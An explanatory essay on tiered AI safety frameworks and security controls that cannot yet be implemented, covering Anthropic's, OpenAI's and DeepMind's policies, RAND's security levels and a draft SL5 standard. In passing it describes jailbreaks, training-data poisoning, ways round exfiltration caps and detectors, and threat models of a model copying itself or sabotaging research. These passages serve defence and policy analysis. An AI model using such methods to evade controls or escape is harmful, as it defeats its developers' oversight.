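# Controls That Cannot Yet Be Implemented in AI Safety Frameworks

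## Capability thresholds, safeguards and tiers

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds advanced AI models sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from those models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve developers had published frameworks by the time METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Many frameworks arrange their protective measures, or controls, in tiers, with stricter tiers required as models grow more capable. Some upper tiers contain controls that no developer can yet implement, and others are named but list no controls. Developers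 and their critics disagree about whether such tiers are useful.

### One commitment, worked through

The basic unit of a framework is the if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability, the developer will hold it back until stated protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea and later joined Anthropic, worked through one example at length in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and very few of those would want to. A widely available model with the same expertise would remove the first limit.

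The "if" half of the promise is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the stricter protections are required. Karnofsky sets it at a model whose coaching could give a malicious person a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep knowledge of the field.

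The first part of the "then" half, which has two, is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the advice. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run a second AI system that watches for them, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge altogether. None of this is easy, because users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its rules.

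The other part protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can undo the model's refusal training and run it without any filter. Theft also spares them the expense of training, which is most of what makes such a model costly to obtain. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, training Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost nearly $200 million, while running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less for every 750 words or so. Both parts are necessary, because filters don't constrain a stolen copy, and users may still talk a model into helping them cause harm even when its weights are secure.

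In Karnofsky's version, a developer that cannot manage both should not release the model or even store it, which gives the promise a consequence.

It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Nobody can run the direct experiment, in which novices would be given a model and a laboratory to see whether they could make a weapon. Evaluators instead use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not use the results to argue strongly that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

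Developers have tended to apply the stricter tier when they only suspect that a model needs it. Anthropic did so in May 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around a model called Astra because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the top level for cyberattack capability in its framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). That caution seems right, but it means that a tier can take effect before anyone has clear evidence of danger, which leaves less time to build the safeguards it requires.

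### Origins and purposes

The general scheme comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published that September by METR, then called ARC Evals. METR proposed that each developer state which AI capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop and improve them. Anthropic (2023) had released the first such policy a week earlier, after METR had begun consulting several parties on the idea. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month in which sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Karnofsky gave three purposes for the effort. The first was to push companies to develop safeguards, since a company that has publicly called a safeguard necessary will go to some trouble to avoid the embarrassment of not having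 it. The second was to have companies try out practices that regulators could later require. Third, he hoped the effort would build agreement about how dangerous models were becoming and what would help. He adds that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal, although many people at the time assumed it was.

### Why the upper tiers came early

The main argument for tiers is that a single standard strict enough for a dangerous model would burden many harmless ones. METR also stressed the political appeal of a conditional standard. People who expect catastrophe soon and people who think the worry is premature can both accept it, because its strict requirements apply only if the dangerous capability appears. Anthropic modelled its tiers loosely on biosafety levels, the US government's graded standards for handling dangerous biological materials.

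Companies write the upper tiers before they need them because safeguards take time to build and capabilities can arrive quickly. A company that expects to reach a threshold in two years can work backwards from it to decide whom to hire now. Anthropic said early on that its security and safety teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for its third tier.

But the same lead time means that frameworks must prescribe protections for models several generations away. Anthropic described its second and third tiers in detail but left the fourth and beyond "largely undefined", hoping to fill them in once it better understood the models concerned. In 2023, METR raised the harder problem that some imaginable abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, would call for protections "very far from what can be achieved today". These might require advances in basic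 science that could take a long and unpredictable time. METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause in such cases.

Karnofsky openly describes how requirements that companies could not meet got into the upper tiers. He and his collaborators asked what would make the risk low, not whether a company could do it. He assumed that companies knew what was feasible and would push back, and he thought that some requirements that looked impossible might turn out to be feasible. Others looked clearly impossible, and he already counted protecting model weights against states among them if powerful AI came soon. He still thought it was worth starting from a consensus that these requirements were desirable. He did not expect people to treat the result as a set of hard promises that were very difficult to revise.

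### Four ladders

Anthropic's tiers, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), are sets of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine which set applies. In the 2025 version of the policy, the CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) described a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. CBRN-4 described one that could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. ASL-3 has been in operation since May 2025. A February 2026 rewrite of the policy separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry.

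RAND's scale grades only security, from SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that a set of defences should stop. *Security*, a talk from the research group FAR.AI, roughly describes SL1 as dealing with amateurs, SL3 with more advanced criminal groups or insiders, and SL5 with a state that has made the company a priority target. RAND based the scale on attackers' resources and skills, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, and treats the levels as points on a continuum. It does not specify which model needs which level, so developers who use the scale have to decide that themselves.

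OpenAI uses two capability levels, described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it could, among other things, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The requirements differ mainly in timing. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development, while a model at Critical needs safeguards against the associated risks during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

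Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels separately for weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation and AI research. Each level is the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. The April 2026 version added "tracked" levels for lesser but still significant risks. It also acknowledges that the company cannot always anticipate the right protections for models beyond the current frontier, and may settle on them only when a model reaches the relevant level.

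### What a requirement commits a developer to

Two frameworks can address the same danger and bind their authors to very different things, depending on how the requirement reads.

A requirement can name a control, or it can name a result and leave the means open. Anthropic (2026) lists plans for ASL-3 on its policy page, including a rule that nobody gets access to model weights without a prompt from a hardware authentication device, a justification and an employee's approval. An inspector can see whether the device and the approvals exist. Anthropic's 2023 policy included a requirement of the second kind for the same tier: non-state attackers should be unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and states should be unable to do so without significant expense. To check that, an inspector has to judge what various attackers could do.

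There are good reasons to define security by outcome rather than by a list of controls. A company could install every control on a list and still have its weights stolen, because one weakness can undo the rest of its security. A list also goes out of date, while the outcome remains what people care about. But an outcome leaves a lot of room for interpretation, even among people who are trying to meet it. Karnofsky recalls that some colleagues at Anthropic took ASL-3 security to mean that even a sophisticated technical employee with authorised access could not steal the weights, while others thought it did not cover such insiders. He considers the first standard unrealistic in the time the company had. He thinks the company probably met the second even without one of the main measures it built for ASL-3, a limit on the rate at which data can leave its systems.

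If a framework requires a device that does not exist, anyone who checks can see that it is missing. Failure is harder to see when the framework requires an unreachable outcome, because no specific component is missing and the developer may sincerely judge that it has come close enough.

The documents also differ in how binding they are. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* obliges the company not to deploy a model that reaches High until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Google DeepMind attaches a "recommended" security level to its critical capability levels, but it may also judge security adequate on other grounds, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Anthropic presented its ASL-3 plans in October 2024 as "non-binding descriptions". RAND imposes no obligation. Its *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends the five-step approach from weights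 to research know-how, offers a framework that is "conditional rather than prescriptive" and describes the protection a developer would probably need against a given attacker.

A requirement worded with a strong verb can still be hard to check. "Sufficiently minimized" is binding, but OpenAI judges what is sufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined findings of everyone in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic called this a research problem and said it had only "moderate confidence" of success. It recorded the goal as complete in October 2026 and has since archived it in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Because the goal had a date and a measure of success, it is easier for an outsider to check than many requirements that use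 the word "must".

The verb in a commitment matters most when a control turns out to be impossible. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (2023), Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the corresponding ASL. Under a promise of that form, a company must stop if nobody can build a required control. If the wording is "should" instead of "must", the missing control becomes a public measure of how far the company falls short. If it is "we plan to", the control is an item on a research agenda. Much of the disagreement about ambitious upper tiers comes from people variously reading the same sentence as a requirement, a standard or a plan.

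If a tier needs a defence against the most capable intelligence services, and no AI company can build one, the developer could respond in three ways. It could list the defence anyway, so that staff, rivals and governments know what safety would take, but it would risk either breaking its word or claiming a success that nobody can check. It could leave the tier blank until it knows more, but it might then have to write the rules in a hurry after the model is finished. Or it could commit only to what it can do, which is honest but may lead readers to think those measures are enough.

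OpenAI has already faced a version of this choice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's 2025 framework, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical thresholds. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had crossed one of them.

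## Controls that cannot yet be implemented, and where the security levels contain them

A research-stage control is one that no developer can yet implement as written, however much it spends this year. "As written" matters because a small change in wording can make an impossible control feasible. A developer may lack other controls only because it has not paid for them. For example, at SL4, the level that should stop most operations by state hacking groups, RAND recommends a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of attackers of that class. Such people are expensive and scarce, but a large AI company could start hiring them now.

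RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights describes both controls that can be implemented now and controls that cannot yet be, in enough detail to tell them apart. RAND said that companies' own frameworks had not yet set out concrete security plans, and it offered its security levels (SLs) as a rough blueprint. The detail matters most at the top three levels, each of which includes all the controls from the levels below it. SL3 should stop insiders, as well as an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million. SL4 should stop an attacker with 100 people, a year and $10 million. SL5 should stop one with 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public.

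### Why a control may be out of reach

Five different obstacles can put a control out of reach, and each needs a different remedy.

Some controls cannot yet be implemented because the science is missing. The clearest case at SL5 is a device that would hold the model's weights and never release them. The organisations that issue the internet's root security certificates already guard their private keys this way, using tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules. RAND proposes a version for AI, in which the model would run inside the device and the hardware would allow only requests to the model and limited further training. RAND considers this far more robust than any other approach in its report, but knows of no existing implementation. Some of the unsolved problems are ordinary engineering, such as keeping the chips' copies of the weights in step during training. Another looks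 more like a research question. Someone who can send the model enough inputs, or train it further and watch how it responds, may be able to work out the weights without copying them. RAND lists how to prevent this among the open questions, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that at SL5 it "avoided solutions that require novel research or for which feasibility is unknown".

Confidential computing was further along, since it already worked in a limited form. It lets a chip process data inside a sealed area, known as a trusted execution environment, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read the data. SL4 includes it for the weights "when available". In mid-2024 the version for graphics chips (GPUs), the processors that run most large AI models, was new and perhaps not ready for production, but RAND included it because its experts agreed overwhelmingly that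 it was important. RAND also set conditions for the sealed area. It should withstand physical attack, which the GPU versions of the time did not, and it should run only audited, signed code that can output nothing except the model's answer. A developer could therefore argue that the control became available when a chip maker first sold the feature, or that it will remain unavailable until some product meets every condition.

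SL4 has a similar requirement without the escape clause. All hardware in the devices must pass a source-code audit, although RAND notes that network cards and GPUs are "currently a particularly large gap". An AI company cannot audit a chip maker's code unless the chip maker shares it. Taken literally, this requirement meant that a developer relying on ordinary GPUs could not meet SL4 in 2024, even though RAND used the phrase "currently not possible" only for SL5.

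Other controls depend on powers that only governments have. At SL5, any system with access to the weights needs protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held intelligence. RAND advises companies to ask the relevant agencies for the full specification, though they do not need official accreditation. Hardware from outside suppliers needs continuous vetting by well-informed sources. For example, RAND suggests that the national security agencies could provide a short list of trusted suppliers.

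Vetting staff is just as difficult. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists, points out that commercial background checks cannot identify worrying contacts with foreign intelligence or financial vulnerability to blackmail. A company could pay for a longer check, but that would not give it access to government files. Some writers conclude that the state should do part of this work. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should treat the security of leading AI companies as a national security responsibility. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme to reach the level that Nevo and his co-authors at RAND had defined.

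A control can also be technically possible but prevent a company from doing its job. SL5 allows a developer to keep the weights on a completely isolated network. Nobody may work on that network alone, and staff may not plug in an outside device to repair it, even if a critical service has gone down. A company could build such a network today for a model used only for research, but could not readily serve millions of customers from it. RAND therefore expects public services to rely on the AI security module, which does not yet exist. Milder versions of the problem begin at SL3, where even authorised staff may not have unrestricted access to the weights. Many existing research workflows break that rule, including those that use popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings.

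This obstacle is the hardest to judge, because the company decides what counts as normal work. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless developers cut access to a few dozen people at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A developer has an interest in calling it infeasible, so its claim that a control would stop its work deserves more scrutiny than a claim that a required chip does not exist.

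Finally, a control may refer to an unfinished document. SL3 includes "future implementation" of CMMC 2.0 Level 3, the top level of a certification scheme for US defence contractors, which the Department of Defense was still drafting when RAND wrote. RAND expected the finished requirements to be useful against persistent non-state attackers. There was no technical barrier, but a developer could not know what it would have to do until the department published the requirements. Undefined tiers, such as those that Anthropic at first left blank, have the same problem on a larger scale.

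Much of SL5 faces none of these obstacles. Armed guards, weekly equipment inspections and bodyguards for senior staff are expensive, but a company can buy them. The level as a whole is out of reach because RAND treats the full list of controls as a minimum, and a few of them cannot yet be implemented. A developer could truthfully report that it had most of SL5 in place while lacking the one device that would protect the weights in daily use.

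### The status of RAND's benchmarks

RAND intended these lists to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them, and warned that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company can compare its defences with the list for SL4, and if it consistently falls short, it is probably not safe from the attackers that SL4 describes. Meeting every item would not prove that it is safe. RAND also defined the levels cautiously. A system at any of the lower four levels "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

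The experts behind the lists mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed much more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 defences were enough against any attacker, which would mean a developer could skip the most difficult controls in SL5. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If they are right, no list of controls will provide the protection SL5 is meant to give, and a framework that requires this protection sets a requirement that can never be met. RAND's conclusion that SL5 is not possible yet falls between these views, and not all of the people it consulted would have accepted it.

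A developer that copies one of these levels into a binding commitment therefore makes the list a requirement, which RAND declined to do. RAND partly invited this by offering the levels to companies as a blueprint. But it also expected to correct the lists over time, and it identified the AI-specific measures, such as filters for hostile inputs, as less reliable than most of the others.

### The draft SL5 standard

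In March 2025 the SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security strategists, set out to turn SL5 into something developers could build. The group is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. Its page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, acknowledges that current best practice does not reach SL5 and says that, by default, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone achieves that level.

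A year later Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of a standard for the Task Force, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to do so. They call this "optionality", because a company would not have to adopt SL5 but would have started preparing early enough to be able to. The contributors they thank include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy, so people responsible for security at two of the leading developers know in some detail what SL5 would take, though the standard notes that being thanked does not imply endorsement.

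The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Many entries contain blanks for each organisation to fill in, and Thiergart and colleagues either fill them or add guidance for AI companies. They cover only 43 controls, chosen because they require buildings, chips and vetted staff that take years to prepare. Later versions will have to add many other controls that SL5 needs. The SL5 Task Force updated a web edition on 4 June 2026 but left the version number at 0.1.

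Chips are the clearest example of why the work has to start early. SL5 needs accelerators (GPUs and similar processors for AI) that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. The accelerator must block that computer from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips, resist tampering and run only signed code. A chip maker has to design these features in before it finalises the silicon, so developers have to ask for them before then.

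Current products fall short in three ways. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the computer's main processor rather than on the accelerator. Commercial chip makers also do not design against physical attacks. And current products cannot stop an attacker from combining operations that are each permitted but together leak data. Two remedies look promising to Thiergart and colleagues. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, checks that operations run in an approved order. The alternative is to restrict the chip to bundles of operations that have already been verified. The security architecture page of the June web edition still described the same gaps.

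This is limited progress since 2024 on SL4's "when available" qualifier. Chip makers sell accelerators with some confidential computing, so a developer would struggle to argue that the technology is unavailable. But the commercial products still fail RAND's condition about physical attack, as they did in 2024. A developer that switched the feature on could reasonably report that it had implemented the control, and a critic could reasonably reply that the control RAND described does not exist.

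A wider group of specialists also sees the hardest parts as unfinished. Gekker and colleagues had participants score possible priorities by importance. Confidential computing ranked fourth, a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given security property) ninth, all as work still to be done. Gekker and colleagues also describe a "five-plus-year timeline" for SL5, at least two years longer than the Task Force's target allows. The two estimates are not for quite the same thing, because the Task Force promises only the ability to switch SL5 on, but its date still looks like the optimistic end of the range.

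The draft avoids needing the missing module by restricting how a protected model may be used. Its secure network has no outside connections and serves only development, training and use within the company. This suits the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, a company whose most valuable model does AI research in-house. Under these rules, a company could not sell access to the same model.

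The controls heavily restrict even work inside the company. The systems that hold the weights may be in several buildings, but no network may connect them directly, and any transfer above a set limit must travel on encrypted physical media. The paper acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train a model across several sites, and speculates that the sites might exchange results once a day by physical delivery.

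Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of staff vetting, which they consider the strongest scheme private companies could feasibly run, but they leave open whether it would be enough without government help. The draft allows a company's own security chief to certify its secure buildings, and they also ask whether this provides meaningful assurance.

### Detection that must resist attackers

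AC-4(15) is the most openly unachievable control in the draft. An AI system takes in huge quantities of outside material, which can hide an attack. Poisoned training data, for example, can plant a weakness that an attacker exploits much later. The original NIST control requires an organisation to examine information that crosses from one security domain to another and to block whatever the organisation has defined as unsanctioned. Thiergart and colleagues define unsanctioned information as attacks on AI models, and they apply the control to everything that a model might take in, including training data, prompts, code, images and audio.

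Thiergart and colleagues add that the detectors "must resist adversarial bypass attacks", meaning that an attacker should not be able to get past a detector by disguising the attack. They call robust detection an open research problem and say that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. SL5 exists to stop such adversaries. They instruct organisations to invest in research, and acknowledge that only breakthroughs would fully deal with the threat.

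So a single control contains three tasks. A developer can install a detector, and an inspector can see it running. The developer can also pay for research, and a small grant would be enough because the draft names no amount. But it cannot make the detector resist a capable attacker. An inspector could not easily tell if it had, because Thiergart and colleagues list how to test or certify that resistance as a question they have not answered. A company with a detector and a research budget could describe the control as "in progress" indefinitely, or dishonestly claim to have implemented it.

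The neighbouring controls help less than they seem to. All outside data must wait in a physically separate staging area until it has passed automated screening, and Thiergart and colleagues write that this keeps "unscreened or malicious data" away from internal systems. It should keep out unscreened data, but malicious data that the detector misses will still get in. Human reviewers are unlikely to catch it, because under AC-4(9), the control on human review, they see only material that the detector has flagged, found ambiguous or failed to process.

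A more useful precaution is to record which version of the detector screened which data, so that the organisation can screen the data again when detection improves. This assumes that today's detector will miss things, and a developer can do it now.

RAND's SL3 benchmark sets a weaker requirement for the same danger. It requires a separate component that identifies and blocks hostile inputs, but does not specify how well that component must perform against an attacker who adapts. A developer can meet this requirement today, possibly with a poor detector. The wording of AC-4(15) is closer to the protection that a model needs, but nobody can comply with it. It also gives a more accurate picture of what is currently possible, provided that readers see the sentence about the open research problem. A compliance table that shows only the code AC-4(15) and a tick omits that sentence.

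### A limit with a number in it

SL4 also contains a control that is much easier to check, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the place that holds the weights. RAND suggests that total output in a year should not exceed, for example, 5 percent of the size of the weights. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or roughly 1.6 kilobytes a second. A thief who used the entire allowance each year, unnoticed, would need 20 years to copy the model.

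The thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND notes that a copy can perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, and that in some models a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, these two reductions shrink the terabyte to about 63 gigabytes, which the thief could collect in 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is a tenth of its actual size, or less. At a tenth, the cap of 50 gigabytes a year delays the thief by only two years. A cautious developer would apply the 5 percent to the smaller size instead, which cuts the allowance to 5 gigabytes a year, or about 160 bytes a second, so that the theft would again take 20 years.

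Anyone with access can check such a limit by sending data out through every connection as fast as the hardware allows and counting what arrives. At 1.6 kilobytes a second, this should be no more than about 137 megabytes a day. If 10 gigabytes arrive in a day, the control has failed. The test could miss a connection that nobody knew about. RAND recommends another SL4 control that covers part of that gap, which is to place software inside the protected area that continually tries to copy itself and reach the internet.

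Numeric limits also let readers find mistakes in the benchmark itself by simple arithmetic, which they cannot do with wording such as "resist adversarial bypass attacks." In one option for SL3, RAND suggests keeping researchers' total output below 1 percent of the weights a year, which is 10 gigabytes for a 1-terabyte model. It then suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher and a ceiling of perhaps 50 accounts. These examples do not fit together, because the quotas would allow a total of 600 gigabytes a year. SL5 also allows 600 gigabytes a year to leave the isolated network, at up to 50 gigabytes a month, but several people must approve each transfer and the SL4 cap still applies to network connections. RAND offers these figures as examples and wants more research on where to set the SL4 threshold.

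The cap is easy to measure, but the people who would have to work under it may still find it unacceptable. At 1.6 kilobytes a second, an installation could send roughly 270 English words a second to all its users combined, which is very little for a popular service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be incredibly useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

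The draft SL5 standard also requires a hardware cap, but Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for it and list the right threshold among their open questions. This gap is easier to fill than the one in AC-4(15), because a developer that installs the hardware has to set some limit, and an inspector can measure it.

A numerical requirement for detection, such as catching 99 percent of a collection of known attacks, would measure performance only on that collection. It would not cover an attacker who invents a new method or alters an old one until it gets through, which is the kind of attacker AC-4(15) is meant to address.

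Some controls specify a number that does little to show whether the control has been met. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND wants reviewers to test every layer separately, which could reveal a weak one. But a layer that passes may still fail against a more capable attacker, so the tests cannot establish that all eight layers meet the requirement.

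### RAND's levels for research know-how

Output caps work only because model weights are so large. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that developers will need some other control if a model is not much larger than the data it needs to send out. Caps offer little protection for the know-how behind a model, because a valuable technique may fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, as RAND observed in July 2026. Such techniques are worth stealing, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months across the language models that researchers had evaluated from 2012 to 2023.

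RAND proposed non-binding levels for this knowledge, from ISL1 to ISL5. An organisation might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights.

The upper levels are hard to implement mainly because they are disruptive and depend on governments, and less because technology is missing. At ISL4, staff would have to report personal relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and give up AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. The company might also plant false information to trace leaks. ISL5 adds on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work with the protected insights. It also calls for staff with security clearances or an equivalent, and isolated buildings that could take years to construct and might require coordination with the government. Each of these levels builds on the matching level for weights, so ISL5 also has the unsolved problems of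 SL5.

RAND considers completely isolating insights extremely difficult and possibly infeasible, since they exist in documents, messages and people's memories. It relies mainly on dividing them into compartments, so that no single employee can disclose them all. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. RAND recognises that this is particularly hard on AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

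## How Anthropic wrote and rewrote its higher tiers

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and none contains a finished set of safeguards for ASL-4. The policy was the first framework of its kind, so it provides the longest record of how a developer handled an upper tier as its models approached it.

### The 2023 sketch of ASL-4

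The comparison with biosafety levels did not hold at the top of the scale, because the strictest biosafety rules cover pathogens that already exist, while ASL-4 would cover systems that nobody had built. Anthropic called the task "building the airplane while flying it" and expected any complete set of definitions written in 2023 to become outdated. It therefore defined only ASL-2 and ASL-3 and promised to define the later tiers in time.

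In general terms, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The detailed version of the promise required only that, before training its first ASL-3 model, Anthropic describe the capabilities that counted as ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. The safeguards could come a little later. If a test showed that a model was close to the next tier, Anthropic had to stop training until it had defined that tier and put its security measures in place.

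Under the 2023 rules, Anthropic could not train a model that needed ASL-4 until it had written the ASL-4 text and the measures existed. Leaving the tier empty therefore blocked such training and did not exempt Anthropic from ASL-4.

All this depended on early warning. Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to set the tests to trigger about a sixfold increase before the level it considered dangerous, so that a model should not be able to go from safe to dangerous between two tests. Anthropic also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

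Near the end of the document, Anthropic guessed at what ASL-4 might involve. A model might qualify if AI had become the main source of national security risk in some area, such as cyberattacks. It might also qualify if it could copy itself and survive in the real world until people made a focused effort to stop it, or if its weights would massively boost a malicious AI programme.

Under the sketch, stealing the weights would have to be prohibitively costly even for a state with help from many employees and the model itself. Anthropic mentioned secure rooms built to intelligence-agency standards, software protection fit for top-secret material, and confidential computing. Automated systems would monitor all use of the model, with alarms that triggered a shutdown, and testers would have to confirm that the model could not do harm faster than the alarms could detect it. Outside auditors would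 check the measures. Anthropic also wanted an "affirmative case", a positive argument that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own.

Anthropic acknowledged that several of these were research-stage controls. It wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally impossible to obtain at the time, and that ASL-4 security would probably take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". It also expected the requirements of ASL-3 to become relevant within a year or two. These estimates meant that serious work on ASL-4 security had to begin almost at once. But Anthropic also warned that the final version of the higher tiers would probably look little like its guesses, so its security team had little reason to start building to them.

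### Thresholds that pointed to unwritten safeguards

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. Anthropic still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but loosened many of its specifics.

The sixfold margin was one of the first provisions Anthropic dropped. Looking back on the policy's first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that it could not predict such a margin with confidence using its existing techniques. It judged the resulting risk minimal and replaced the margin with informal forecasts of how much a model might improve before the next round of tests.

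On 31 March 2025, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next tier in advance. It explained in the changelog, which also appears in version 2.2 (2025), that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so preparing a complete set of tests for each tier would add needless complexity. Anthropic would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

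This argument has some merit, because a model might need stronger security without needing stronger filters, and a single number for the whole model doesn't show the difference. But Anthropic kept using the discrete levels for its safeguards, and two of its thresholds now referred to ASL-4 standards that it had not written.

The first was CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Anthropic defined it as a model's ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. It expected such a model to need ASL-4 safeguards for deployment and security, and planned to explain those safeguards "in a future update".

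The second was AI R&D-5, for models that dramatically speed up AI development. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to early 2024, multiplying a 4.2-fold annual increase in computing power by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. Two years of such growth come to roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35 is 1,225), and a model would cross the threshold if the effective compute of the world's best models were growing that much in one year. It would then need at least ASL-4 security, and perhaps something stronger. Anthropic said only that ASL-4 security would protect the weights from states.

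By the time ASL-3 came into operation in May 2025, Anthropic had kept part of its original promise. It had described capabilities that would call for ASL-4, but it had not published fixed tests for them, because version 2.0 had replaced fixed tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Most readers would have taken a definition of ASL-4 to include its safeguards, but Anthropic had not defined those either. Its new deadline for them was "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before it trained or deployed a model that had reached the threshold.

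Anthropic wrote a procedure for failing to meet the ASL-3 standard in time, but not for failing to meet ASL-4. Under the ASL-3 procedure, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, and it would pause the training of any model that was equally or more capable.

It nevertheless wrote in the same document that it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". Karnofsky did not share that confidence about the upper tiers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalls starting to push for the 2026 rewrite in February 2025, a month before version 2.1 came out. He saw no plausible way to protect weights from state-backed programmes in the time available, short of pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting models so heavily that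 it would have a similar effect. For a year, then, Anthropic publicly expressed confidence in safeguards that the person who went on to lead the rewrite considered out of reach, though a company can reasonably keep a policy in force while its staff argue about it.

### The insider footnote

Version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, changed one footnote, on ASL-3 security. Anthropic called the revision minor and put ASL-3 security into operation later that month.

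The old ASL-3 standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic's new footnote excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so an employee no longer had to be working for a state to fall outside the standard.

The change was larger than it looks because Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. An insider was sophisticated if they had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, and "basic" otherwise. ASL-3 therefore still required strong controls against basic insiders, but no longer required protection from employees who had or could request such access.

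Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not justify more protection against theft of the model's weights. On weapons, it mainly worried that large numbers of people would get hold of an unguarded model, and it thought this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) than through theft. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal the weights. On AI research, it worried that a model might sabotage work inside the company, which does not depend on theft.

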